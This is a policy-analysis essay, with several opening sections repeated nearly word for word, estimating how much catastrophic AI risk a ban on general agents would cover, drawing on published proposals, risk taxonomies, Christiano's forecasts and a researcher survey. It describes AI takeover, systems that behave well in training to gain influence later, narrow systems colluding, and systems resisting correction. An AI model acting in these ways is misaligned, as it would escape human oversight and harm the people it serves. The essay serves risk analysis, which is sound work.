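# How much of the estimated catastrophic risk from AI comes from general agents, and how much a narrow-only regime would cover

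## What would a narrow-only regime forbid, and which kinds of AI risk are there?

A narrow-only regime would forbid anyone to build or use general agents, which are AI systems that can handle most kinds of intellectual task and can plan and act towards goals with little human direction. It would permit narrow AI, which is built for one domain or task, such as protein design or driving. Several proposals for preventing an AI catastrophe are based on how general and how autonomous a system is, and a narrow-only regime is one of the simplest.

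How much of the catastrophic risk from AI a ban on general agents would cover, if narrow AI were still allowed, depends on where the catastrophes would come from. The ban might cover nearly all of the risk if most of it comes from AI systems slipping out of human control, but it would miss a good deal if most of it comes from people using specialised tools to make pathogens. Researchers usually sort AI risk by cause, while the ban would apply to certain kinds of AI system, so estimating its coverage requires working out which kinds of system each risk involves.

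### Narrow AI, generality and agency

AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is narrow AI. However good it gets at proteins, it cannot do other jobs. In *Keep the Future Human*, a book-length essay against building smarter-than-human general AI, Anthony Aguirre (2025) describes the difference between narrow and general AI as predictable scope. People cannot foresee a top chess program's moves, but they know it will play chess. A general system has no such predictable scope. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-4 to produce text, and it gained many abilities that its trainers had neither predicted nor intended.

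*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as systems that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals. A trading bot is a simple example, since it watches prices and places its own orders to make a profit. The paper divides agency into affordances (the range of actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence (knowledge, and the ability to reason with it). Each comes in degrees, and one can be missing while the others are strong. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but have no affordances. The paper's central claim is that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers it describes, so that removing any one of them would deal with most ways of losing control. A narrow-only regime relies on this claim when it allows narrow agents,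 which are tolerable because their intelligence is limited to one domain.

A narrow-only regime would plainly permit driving systems, the standard example of narrow agents, even though they act continuously without a human driver and can kill people. Bengio and colleagues think such systems might be safe to operate if the limits on their abilities make loss of control unlikely enough. They also suggest restricting each system's actions to its domain, and they worry that several narrow AI systems could collude.

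A general system that only answers questions is harder to classify. Bengio and colleagues want to build one, called Scientist AI, which would form theories about the world and report how probable an answer is. It would have no lasting goals and no means of acting beyond giving that probability. By the definitions above, it is neither narrow AI nor a general agent, so the prohibition would allow it even though the name "narrow-only" suggests otherwise. That leaves a risk uncovered, because someone who wants to design a biological weapon mostly needs answers, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse their system this way. They also describe how a user could turn it into an agent by asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the action with other software, feeding back what happened, and asking again. The consistent reading is that the ban does not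 cover harm people could do with the answers alone, but does cover the system once somebody builds this loop around it, because it is then a general agent.

Narrow tools can also be combined into a general system. In the "Engineering the future" chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre recommends composite systems in which no single component comes near general human-level ability and only the whole is both general and highly capable, provided people can monitor the parts and control the whole. Without that monitoring and control, the composite is a general agent built from lawful parts. A regulator who inspected each component separately would find nothing to forbid, so the definition has to apply to the assembled system.

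### Where published proposals draw the line

Four proposals from 2025 show how much room there is for disagreement, and none of them draws exactly the line of a narrow-only regime.

Bengio and colleagues focus on agency. They want developers to move away from generalist agents and towards non-agentic systems, which could still have broad knowledge. They propose a research programme and make a policy argument for it, but they don't draft a law. They expect some companies to build general agents anyway, in which case Scientist AI, the non-agentic system they want to build, could check the agents' proposed actions and block the dangerous ones.

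Aguirre adds a third property. He locates the most acute risk where high autonomy, generality and intelligence meet, and he would place strict liability on developers of systems that combine all three. Developers of weak, narrow or passive systems could claim a safe harbour, under which ordinary liability rules would apply. A capable but limited personal assistant that acts by itself would qualify as weak, but a narrow-only regime would forbid it if it could handle most kinds of intellectual task. To qualify as passive, a system must remain very limited in its ability to act even after modest modification. Because the loop that Bengio and colleagues describe is so simple, I would not assume that a strong general question-answerer meets this condition.

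## What would a narrow-only regime forbid, and which kinds of AI risk are there?

Several proposals for preventing a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) are based on how many kinds of task a system can do and how far it acts without human direction. A narrow-only regime is about the simplest version of this idea. It would permit narrow AI, which is built for one domain or task, such as protein design or driving. It would forbid anyone to build or use general agents, which are AI systems that can handle most kinds of intellectual task and can plan and act towards goals with little human direction.

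A narrow-only regime would allow narrow AI and ban general agents. How much of the catastrophic risk from AI the ban would cover depends on where that risk comes from. It might cover nearly all of the risk if most of it comes from AI systems slipping out of human control, but it would miss a good deal if most comes from people using specialised tools to make pathogens. Researchers usually classify AI risks by cause, whereas the ban would apply to kinds of AI system, so estimating its coverage requires working out which kinds of system each risk involves.

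### Narrow AI, generality and agency

AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is narrow AI because it cannot take on another job, however good it gets at this one. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building smarter-than-human general AI, Anthony Aguirre (2025) describes the difference between narrow and general AI as one of predictable scope. A top chess program may make moves that nobody foresees, but it will predictably only play chess. A general system has no such boundary. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-4 to produce text, and it developed many abilities that its trainers had neither predicted nor intended.

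Agency is a separate matter. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as systems that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals. A bot that trades on a financial market is an agent because it watches prices and places its own orders to make a profit. The paper divides agency into affordances (the range of actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence (knowledge, and the ability to reason with it). All three come in degrees, and one can be missing while another is strong. For example, a person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but have no affordances. The paper's central claim is that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers it describes, so removing any one would deal with most ways of losing control. A narrow-only regime relies on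 this claim when it permits narrow agents, which it tolerates because their intelligence is limited to one domain.

A driving system is the standard example of a narrow agent. It acts on the world without a human driver, and it can kill people. Bengio and colleagues think such systems might be safe to operate if the limits on their abilities make loss of control unlikely enough, and they suggest also restricting the available actions to the domain. They worry, however, that several narrow AI systems could collude. A narrow-only regime would still plainly permit a driving system.

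Some general systems would only answer questions. Bengio and colleagues want to build one, called Scientist AI, which would form theories about the world and report how probable an answer is, with no lasting goals and no way of acting beyond giving that probability. By the definitions above, it is neither narrow AI nor a general agent. A narrow-only regime would therefore allow it despite the regime's name, because the ban covers only general agents. But someone who wants to design a biological weapon may need answers more than actions, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse their system this way. They also describe how a user could turn it into an agent by asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the action with other software, reporting the result back, and asking again. Read consistently, the ban doesn't cover harm that people could do with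 the answers alone, but it does forbid the system once somebody builds this loop around it, because it is then a general agent.

Narrow tools can also be joined into a general system. In the "Engineering the future" chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre recommends composite systems in which no single component comes near general human-level ability and only the whole is both general and highly capable, provided that people can monitor the parts and control the whole. Without that condition, the composite may be a general agent assembled from lawful parts. A regulator who inspected the components one at a time would find nothing to forbid, so the definition has to apply to the assembled system.

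### Where published proposals draw the line

Four proposals from 2025 show how much room there is for disagreement, and none of them draws exactly the line of a narrow-only regime.

Bengio and colleagues focus on agency. They want developers to move from generalist agents to non-agentic systems, such as their proposed Scientist AI, which could still have broad knowledge. They offer a research programme and a policy argument, not a draft law. They acknowledge that companies may build general agents anyway, and suggest that Scientist AI could then check the agents' proposed actions and block the dangerous ones.

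Aguirre considers the risk most acute in systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and he would place strict liability on their developers. Developers of weak, narrow or passive systems could claim a safe harbour, under which ordinary liability rules would apply. A trustworthy but limited personal assistant that acts by itself could qualify as weak, but a narrow-only regime would forbid it if it could handle most kinds of intellectual task. To qualify as passive, a system must remain very limited in its ability to act even after modest modification. It is not obvious that a strong general question-answerer would meet this condition, given how simple the loop in Bengio and colleagues' example is.

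Aguirre's scheme also doesn't flatly ban the triple combination. A developer could seek approval in advance with a safety case, a documented argument that the risk stays within set bounds. The scheme does ban computing power above 10^27 arithmetic operations in training or 10^20 per second in use, until countries agree to lift the ban.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets its limits by computing power alone. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and require approval and monitoring from 10^22 upwards. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would rather set limits by what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. The treaty would back up the thresholds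 by restricting research into more capable general AI, and a technical body could grant exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses it deems safe.

Unlike a narrow-only regime, the treaty would require an exception for a very large narrow model and would let general agents that already existed when it took effect stay in use, with a cap on further training. By the paper's count, between 50 and 100 models were above the 10^24 line by mid-2025. Whether anyone could enforce such a treaty is a separate question.

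*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes limiting how much agency an AI system may have. It would measure how rigidly a language-model agent holds its preferences, how independently it operates, and how persistently it pursues a goal past obstacles. Probes would read these traits from the model's internal activity, and "agency sliders" would shift that activity up or down. Regulators could then set a limit for each field of use and a hard ceiling for all of them. The paper says the method still needs empirical testing. If the method worked, the same general model would be legal at one setting and illegal at another, and a fair number of general agents would presumably fall below the ceiling, whereas a narrow-only regime would forbid general agents at any setting.

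### Four sources of risk

*Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short essay by Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), is the usual starting point for sorting AI risk by cause. At the time, analysts mostly divided the subject into misuse, where people use AI unethically or maliciously, and accidents, where AI systems behave in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added what they called the structural perspective, which covers harm that a technology does by changing the situation people are in, even when it works as designed and those people mean well. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables, on one contested reading, forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation. Their AI example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side keeping weapons that would survive a first strike. If AI made missiles and submarines easier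 to track, a government could fear for its deterrent and escalate first in a crisis, and the war that followed need not involve any AI system.

In that scheme an accident is any harm from unintended behaviour. A car that misreads the road belongs there, and so does an AI system that works against its makers in pursuit of some goal. For a ban on general agents these two cases could hardly be more different, since a narrow system can misread a road and it is hard to picture one taking control of the future. It therefore makes sense to split misalignment off as a source of its own, which gives the following four:

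- **Misalignment:** an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend.
- **Misuse:** people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example to make weapons, attack computers or seize power.
- **Accident:** an error or malfunction does harm that nobody meant, and the system pursues no goal of its own. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, trace this risk to the fragility of machine learning in places such as power plants, financial markets and weapons.
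- **Structural risk:** AI changes incentives and power between people, firms and states in a harmful way, with no single culprit or fault.

Other authors cut the field differently. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, surveys a long list of schemes and finds the choice of categories fairly subjective. One of them, by Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), has the four causes malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a large collective review, has chapters on malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and treat accidents as something that makes all of these worse. Roughly, the categories line up like this:

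| Source of risk | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Hendrycks and colleagues | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Grey and Segerie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Accident | Rogue AIs | Malfunctions (loss of control) | Misalignment |
| Misuse | Misuse | Malicious use | Malicious use | Misuse |
| Accident | Accident | Organizational risks | Malfunctions (reliability) | An amplifier of other risks |
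| Structural risk | Structure | AI race | Systemic risks | Systemic risks |

The categories of risk are less distinct than they appear in the table. "Malfunctions" includes both accidents and misalignment, so we could learn little about general agents from a probability for malfunctions as a whole unless someone divided it between the two. "Loss of control" is not equivalent to misalignment either. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, distinguish misalignment from "pure malfunctions" and think that either could trigger a loss of control once an AI system has enough access and permissions.

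"Organizational risks" overlap with both accident and structural risk. In 2018, for example, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The last step was an accident with structural causes. The forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* accepts such overlap as part of the concept.

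Negligence is also hard to classify. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* reads its author as attributing a substantial part of existential risk, perhaps most of it, to events that nobody intends but somebody negligently allows. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replies that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. On that usage, which fits the definitions above, an event can result from negligence and still count as an accident.

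Concentrated power can count as misuse if a group seizes it, or as structural risk if it builds up through ordinary competition. Bengio and colleagues take seriously the case of a person who deliberately releases a self-preserving AI, perhaps because they want machines to replace humanity. That would be misuse, but it could lead to an AI takeover, in which AI systems rather than people control the future.

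Probabilities can be added up only if each scenario is counted once. The most workable rule is to classify scenarios by the last step before the harm, and to call a risk structural only when that step involves neither misuse nor a fault in the system. A race between companies that ends in a takeover by a misaligned system then counts under misalignment. The drawback is that this rule will make structural risk look smaller than Zwetsloot and Dafoe would think right, since they wrote their essay to draw attention away from the last step.

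### What a probability of catastrophe means

An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash by counting past crashes. No AI catastrophe on the scale considered here has ever occurred, so the published figures are subjective probabilities, which express how strongly a person believes something will happen. Two well-informed people can give very different figures without either miscalculating. Bengio and colleagues find the likelihood of losing control so hard to determine that they base their case for caution on the severity of the outcome.

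A subjective probability means little unless its author says how much harm it refers to. Chin counts several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order, as catastrophic. Grey and Segerie set the threshold at about a tenth of the world's population being affected, or some 800 million people. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects, so a disaster could kill hundreds of millions of people without being existential.

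The time horizon matters as much. A constant risk of 1% a year comes to just under 10% over ten years and about 53% over seventy-five, so two forecasters who agree on the annual risk could publish figures that differ by more than a factor of five. Some estimates are also conditional. Scher and colleagues quote a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome if someone develops AI that outperforms humans at all tasks. In the same paragraphs, they quote company leaders and scientists who attached no such condition and described the bad outcome in different terms.

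These choices affect both the total risk and the share of it that requires general agents. With a low threshold of harm, a power grid failure or an attack with one engineered pathogen may count, and narrow AI might be enough to cause either. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive catastrophes that come from AI as a tool, and that systems able to permanently disempower people pose a greater and less reversible danger. If they are right, raising the threshold from mass death to extinction increases the share of risk that the ban covers, because it removes much of the misuse and accident risk from the count but leaves most of the misalignment risk.

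## How is the share of risk from general agents calculated?

Working out coverage takes two numbers for each of the four sources of risk. One is the source's share of the total, such as the fraction of all catastrophic AI risk that comes from misuse. The other is its dependence, the fraction of the risk from that source that would not exist without general agents. Multiply the two numbers for each source, then add up the four products:

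coverage = (misalignment's share × its dependence) + (misuse's share × its dependence) + (accidents' share × their dependence) + (structural risk's share × its dependence)

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe of a given size by a given date at 10%. Of those 10 percentage points, 5 come from misalignment, 3 from misuse, 1 from accidents and 1 from structural risk. Suppose misalignment has a dependence of 1, misuse and structural risk 0.5 each, and accidents 0. Multiplying each source's share of the risk by its dependence gives 0.50 for misalignment, 0.15 for misuse, 0.05 for structural risk and 0 for accidents. These add up to a coverage of 70%. The ban would apply to the systems behind 7 of the 10 points, and the other 3 would remain even if everybody obeyed it.

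The dependence values matter more for some forecasters than for others. If misalignment depends entirely on general agents and makes up 90% of a forecaster's estimated risk, coverage is at least 90% whatever the other three dependence values are. If misalignment makes up only 20%, coverage could be anywhere from 20% to 100%, depending almost entirely on those three values.

### The same calculation in epidemiology

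Epidemiologists use a measure of the same form, the population attributable fraction, which is the share of disease cases that would not have occurred if nobody had been exposed to some risk factor. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) defines it as the average risk in the whole population minus the risk among the unexposed, divided by the average risk. For AI, this is the total probability of catastrophe minus the probability in a world without general agents, divided by the total. In the example above, the total is 10% and the probability without general agents is 3%, which again gives 70%. Splitting the sum by source does not change the result as long as each catastrophe belongs to exactly one source. Researchers use the same kind of sum when exposure comes in several categories. For example, *A relevant long-term impact of the circulation of a potentially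 contaminated vaccine*, a study of the sheep and goat disease scrapie on Italian farms, multiplies each category's share of cases by the fraction of those cases due to the exposure, then adds the results.

The parallel also gives a second way to think about dependence. Talbot, Mésidor and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of attributable fractions for time-to-event outcomes*, give a standard formula for the fraction of risk due to an exposure: (R − 1)/R, where R is the factor by which the exposure multiplies the risk. If general agents double the risk of a misuse catastrophe, its dependence is one half. If they quadruple the risk, it is three quarters, and if they multiply it by ten, it is 0.9. Dependence reaches 1 only if there would be no risk without them. Some forecasters will find it easier to estimate R than to estimate the fraction directly.

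Levine warns that defining an exposure broadly produces a large fraction without adding any knowledge. For example, if being over 15 is treated as a risk factor for breast cancer, it accounts for 100% of cases. Similarly, a regulator who classed every language model as a general agent would increase the share of risk the ban covers without learning anything about which systems are dangerous.

Levine also warns that the fraction, which describes what would happen if the extra risk disappeared and nothing else changed, means little unless somebody can name an intervention that would bring that about. Her example is obesity, where better diets and mass liposuction would both reduce people's weight but would have very different effects on deaths. A ban on general agents would change other things too, since some companies and some attackers would put more effort into narrow tools. Coverage therefore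 measures how much of the risk falls within the ban's scope, which may differ from how much the ban would remove.

### What went wrong and what had to exist

Risk can be sorted by what went wrong or by which technology had to exist for the catastrophe to happen. Public health statistics keep these two approaches separate. For the Global Burden of Disease study, Wang, Naghavi and colleagues (2016), in *Global, regional, and national life expectancy, all-cause mortality, and cause-specific mortality*, assigned every death to exactly one cause, so that the causes add up to the 55.8 million deaths they estimated for 2015. A smoker who dies of a heart attack is counted once, under heart disease. To estimate how many people would have lived if tobacco did not exist, a researcher has to add up the share of deaths due to tobacco from heart disease, lung cancer and many other causes. *Systematic review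 of general burden of disease studies using disability-adjusted life years* calls the first approach categorical attribution and the second counterfactual attribution.

Suppose a terrorist group uses a general agent to plan a pathogen attack, order the materials and guide the laboratory work, and could not have managed without it. The attack is classed as misuse when risks are sorted by cause, but it depends on a general agent, so a narrow-only regime would cover it. Using misalignment's share of the risk as the share such a regime would cover therefore assumes that no risk from misuse, accidents or structural causes depends on general agents. Misalignment's share is still a useful lower bound on coverage, provided that misalignment catastrophes require general agents.

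Shares of risk by technology, unlike shares by cause, can add up to more than 100%. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* gives an example from medicine. Researchers had attributed 39.1% of the world's deaths from oesophageal cancer to smoking, 31.8% to alcohol, 19.0% to diets low in fruit, 18.6% to high body mass and 7.3% to chewing tobacco, for a total of 115.8%. Each figure is correct, but the total exceeds 100% because some people who both smoked and drank would have avoided the disease if they had given up either one, so their deaths count towards both.

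The pathogen attack may also have needed both a general agent and mail-order DNA, in which case controls on either would have stopped it. So if a ban on general agents covers 74% of the risk, other policies could also cover part of that 74%.

### Paul Christiano's estimate of 2023

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. In 2023 he published a set of probabilities reflecting his views at the time. They suit this calculation unusually well because their main parts don't overlap. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, a forum post, reproduces them with charts.

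Christiano gave a 46% probability that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, by which he meant AI able to make human labour obsolete. The 46 points had three parts:

- 22 points for an AI takeover. Systems that people build would take over in 15 of these, and in the other 7 those systems would stay under control but build smarter ones that did not.
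- 9 points for the death of most humans by other routes, such as more destructive war or terrorism.
- 15 points for other failures during a period of very fast technological change. His examples were people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments.

When the risk is sorted by cause, takeover accounts for 22 of the 46 points, or 48%. By that count, a ban on general agents would cover about half of the risk.

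If the risk is sorted by technology instead, a narrow-only regime would cover close to 100% of it. All three parts of the estimate assume AI that can replace human labour, and any system or group of systems that could do so would count as a general agent. The regime would therefore forbid the technology that triggers all 46 points.

This second answer depends partly on how Christiano framed his estimate, because the ten-year window starts only once somebody has built powerful AI. Wars and terrorist attacks also happen in decades without powerful AI, and narrow AI could make them deadlier. Some of the 9 points would presumably remain under a ban, and so would some of the 15, since a government can build a dystopia with face recognition and informers. If general agents doubled the risk of these outcomes, the dependence of both parts would be one half. Coverage would then be (22 + 4.5 + 7.5)/46,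 or 74%. The value of one half is only illustrative.

Christiano also gave figures for deaths alone. He put 20% on most humans dying within the same ten years, with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other routes. By cause, takeover's share is 11/20, or 55%. With the same range of dependence values for the parts other than takeover, the results are:

| Dependence of the other parts | Coverage, all irreversible damage | Coverage, deaths of most humans |
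|---|---|---|
| 0 (sorting by cause) | 48% | 55% |
| 0.25 | 61% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 78% |
| 0.75 | 87% | 89% |
| 1 (sorting by technology, as he framed it) | 100% | 100% |

The figures for deaths are higher because Christiano thought that half of takeovers would leave most people alive, while well over half of the non-takeover risk involved no mass death. The difference is small, and in his numbers the result depends far more on the assumed dependence between the risks than on whether we count deaths or lasting damage.

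His 9 and 15 points don't correspond exactly to misuse, accident and structural risk. Terrorism is misuse, a war might be misuse or structural, a dystopia could be either, and nothing in the list is plainly an accident. This mismatch doesn't affect the total as long as both parts have the same dependence. Coverage would be 77% if the deaths had a dependence of 0.25 and the other failures 0.75, and 71% if the two values were swapped.

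Some of these points may not be AI risk at all. Christiano was reluctant to describe the non-takeover deaths as "from AI", because he thought AI and other technologies would speed up change in general, and something else might then kill people soon afterwards. Excluding those 9 points raises takeover's share of the remaining 37 to 59%, and its share of the deaths from 55% to 100%. This would not make the ban more effective, because the wars that cause the excluded deaths would still happen.

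The total could also be too small. A commenter on the forum post with the charts objects that "good" and "irreversibly messed up" futures leave out a dictatorship that AI keeps in place for a very long time but not forever. If outcomes of this kind added 10 points to the total, takeover's share by cause would fall from 48% (22/46) to 39% (22/56), even though the estimated risk of takeover had not changed.

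These percentages are not very reliable, even to the nearest ten points. Christiano warned that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. If the total rose from 33% to 66% while takeover stayed at 22%, takeover's share by cause would fall from 67% to 33%. His estimates also assumed that people would make realistic efforts to prevent a takeover, and he gave higher figures if nobody tried.

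### What he has said since

In November 2026, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia). He also saw meaningful risk in the next six to twelve months. By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge, and that a person could no more stop them than stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) reports this definition and his estimate that, if development continues as fast as possible, a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip". Christiano hopes the real risk is lower because governments may slow development down.

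Paul Christiano had already given unconditional figures when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. A few days after the lectures, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the one-year risk looked more like 10% than 1% (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The change may be small, since his earlier figure of 4% was already proportionally closer to 10%, which is two and a half times as large, than to 1%, which is a quarter as large.

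Christiano has become more worried about the near future, but takeover's share of the risk may not have gone up. These statements give no new figures for wars, dystopias and other risks, and he may have raised those estimates too.

### Errors to avoid

Most published estimates summarise the answers of many people, usually by the median, the middle answer when all of them stand in order. Medians behave badly in this kind of calculation. Here are three invented forecasters who disagree about both the size of the risk and its source:

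| | Takeover | Other catastrophes | Total | Takeover's share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 1% | 10% | 11% | 9% |
| Forecaster B | 5% | 1% | 6% | 83% |
| Forecaster C | 30% | 3% | 33% | 91% |
| Median | 5% | 3% | 11% | 83% |
| Mean | 12% | 4.7% | 16.7% | 61% |

**The medians of the parts do not add up to the median of the total.** The median estimate is 5% for takeover and 3% for other catastrophes, which sum to 8%, but the median total is 11%. The totals differ because a different forecaster gives the middle estimate for each quantity, not because a source of risk is missing. The means do add up, with 12% and 4.7% summing to 16.7%.

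To find what share of the risk a typical respondent attributes to takeover, one has to calculate each person's share and then take the median. For the three forecasters, that median is 83%, and two of them put the share above four fifths. Dividing the median for takeover by the median total instead gives 5/11, or 45%, and dividing 5 by the sum of the median parts gives 63%. Dividing the means gives 72%, which is defensible but depends heavily on forecaster C, who contributed 30 of the 36 takeover points. Calculating the median share requires the individual answers, so it can't be done for a survey that published only medians.

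When categories overlap, adding them up counts the same catastrophe twice. Christiano's headline figures included 22% for takeover, 20% for most humans dying and 15% for other failures. These add up to 57%, but his total was 46%, because the 11% chance of a takeover in which most humans die is included in both of the first two figures. Takeover's share of the total is therefore 22/46, or 48%, rather than 22/57, or 39%. Overlap is harder to spot when two separate events could both happen. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to a takeover and 40% to an engineered pandemic, and thinks they are independent. The chance of both is 12%, so the chance of at least one is 58%. Takeover's share of that risk ranges from 31%, if the 12 points are all counted under the pandemic, to 52%, if they are all counted under takeover. Classifying each scenario by the last step before the harm settles where those points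 belong, but few surveys have asked respondents to do this.

**A share is meaningless if its numerator and denominator use different thresholds.** Dividing Christiano's 22% for takeover by his 20% for deaths gives 110%, which is impossible for a share. The same error is harder to notice when dividing the 11 points of takeover deaths by the 46 points of irreversible damage, because the result is a plausible 24%. The 11 points cover only outcomes in which most people die, but the 46 points also include outcomes in which most people survive.

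**The estimates must also cover the same period and assume the same conditions.** Replacing the 22% for takeover in the 2023 breakdown with Christiano's three-year figure of 15%, while leaving the other 24 points alone, would lower takeover's share to 15/39, or 38%. That would wrongly suggest he had become less concerned about takeover, because the new figure covers three years from 2026, while the old ones covered ten years from the arrival of powerful AI. Using the coin-flip figure of 50% instead would raise the share to 50/74, or 68%, but that figure holds only if nobody slows down. A short forecast also can't safely be extended to a longer period, because the yearly risk may change. A 4% risk in each of three years comes to 11.5%, so if the first year's risk is 4%, Christiano's 15% implies about 6% a year in the second and third years.

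The share can depend on the time horizon, even when every figure uses the same one. Talbot and colleagues note that the fraction of disease cases due to an exposure can change over time, so each figure needs a date. For AI the effect could be large. Suppose that narrow tools add half a percentage point of catastrophic risk every year, and that general agents add nothing for two years and then 2 points a year. Ignoring compounding, a ban on general agents would cover none of the risk over two years, 71% over five and 76% over ten.

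## How did AI safety researchers divide the risk between scenarios?

Christiano's figures are one person's view. The most useful source for a group's view is *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021), which asked researchers in AI safety and governance directly how the risk divides. Of the 135 people invited in August 2020, from organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the funder Open Philanthropy and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, 75 responded.

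Respondents had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had already happened, then give the probability that it had come about in each of five ways, or in some other way. This wording helps, because someone who puts the total risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 60% can still give comparable answers about where it comes from. The answers don't cover catastrophes from which humanity would recover. The five scenarios were:

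- **Superintelligence:** a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the future contains very little that people value.
- **Influence-seeking:** developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and once the systems are capable enough, humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
- **Easily measured goals:** AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future.
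- **War:** humans fight a war that becomes an existential catastrophe, and would not have done so without developments in AI.
- **Misuse:** one or more people or groups cause the catastrophe by deliberately misusing AI, outside a war of that kind.

The influence-seeking and easily measured goals scenarios both come from Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. Classified by the four sources of risk, three of the listed scenarios are misalignment, one is misuse, and the war scenario is largely structural. Accidents would have to go under "other".

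### What the respondents answered

As a group, the researchers did not favour any one scenario. The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for "other", while the means were 15 to 18% and 25% respectively. The median of respondents' totals for the three misalignment scenarios was 50%, but the three separate medians sum to at most 37.5%. These figures can differ because the median of a sum need not equal the sum of the medians.

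Individual respondents had much stronger views than the group figures suggest. 96% gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, and 64% did so for at least three. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. By the group figure, a ban on general agents would cover 50% of the risk, but it would cover at least 70% for a person who put 70% on superintelligence, and possibly far less for a person who put 70% on misuse.

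On average, answers differed from the mean by 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. The difference would have been about 28 points if respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different scenario, so opinion was divided but not completely polarised. When a reader asked whether people who favoured one scenario also tended to favour another, Clarke found only weak correlations. The correlations might have been stronger if the survey had not told people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

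The respondents didn't trust their own estimates much. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant choosing answers at random and 6 meant being as sure as they would be about the odds for a fair die.

*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post that draws on the survey's unpublished full paper, reports that people in government and policy work worried somewhat more about war and misuse, while technical researchers worried more about AI systems optimising for the wrong thing. The difference was roughly 10% versus 15%, so a survey with more policy people would probably have given misalignment a slightly smaller share.

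Clarke and colleagues report that 69% of survey respondents had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since entering the field. If that probability moved to influence-seeking, which also needs general agents, the share of risk that a narrow-only regime would cover stayed the same, but it may have fallen if the probability moved to war or misuse.

### Do easily measured goals need general agents?

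Superintelligence and influence-seeking both need general agents, almost by definition. A system that works in only one domain can't dominate the world. An influence-seeking system must understand the world well enough to work out that behaving well in training will win it influence later, which a protein model can't do. If only these two scenarios are counted, a narrow-only regime would cover 30 to 36% of the estimated risk, based on the researchers' mean estimates.

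Adding the scenario of easily measured goals brings the total to 50%, but narrow AI might be enough to cause that scenario. Christiano argues in *What failure looks like* that machine learning works best on goals people can score over a short period. For example, it is easier to train a system to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime. He worries that as companies, police forces and legislatures hand more of their work to such systems, the scores will keep improving while the outcomes they were meant to measure get worse, and human reasoning will gradually lose its power to steer society.

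Optimising a bad measure doesn't require general intelligence, and sometimes doesn't require AI. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) gives the example of CompStat, which American police departments use to track crime. CompStat also affects officers' pay and promotion. One year, New York's reported crime rate was down 80%, but officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%.

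That is bad policing, and people can still fix it. An existential catastrophe requires that they never can. Clarke describes five obstacles that might stop them:

- Companies and governments that gave up the systems would fall behind their competitors.
- People who profit from the systems would lobby against regulation.
- Reasonable people would disagree about whether anything was wrong, since the official figures would look excellent.
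- Society would come to depend on the systems and would lose the skills needed to replace them.
- The systems themselves would resist correction.

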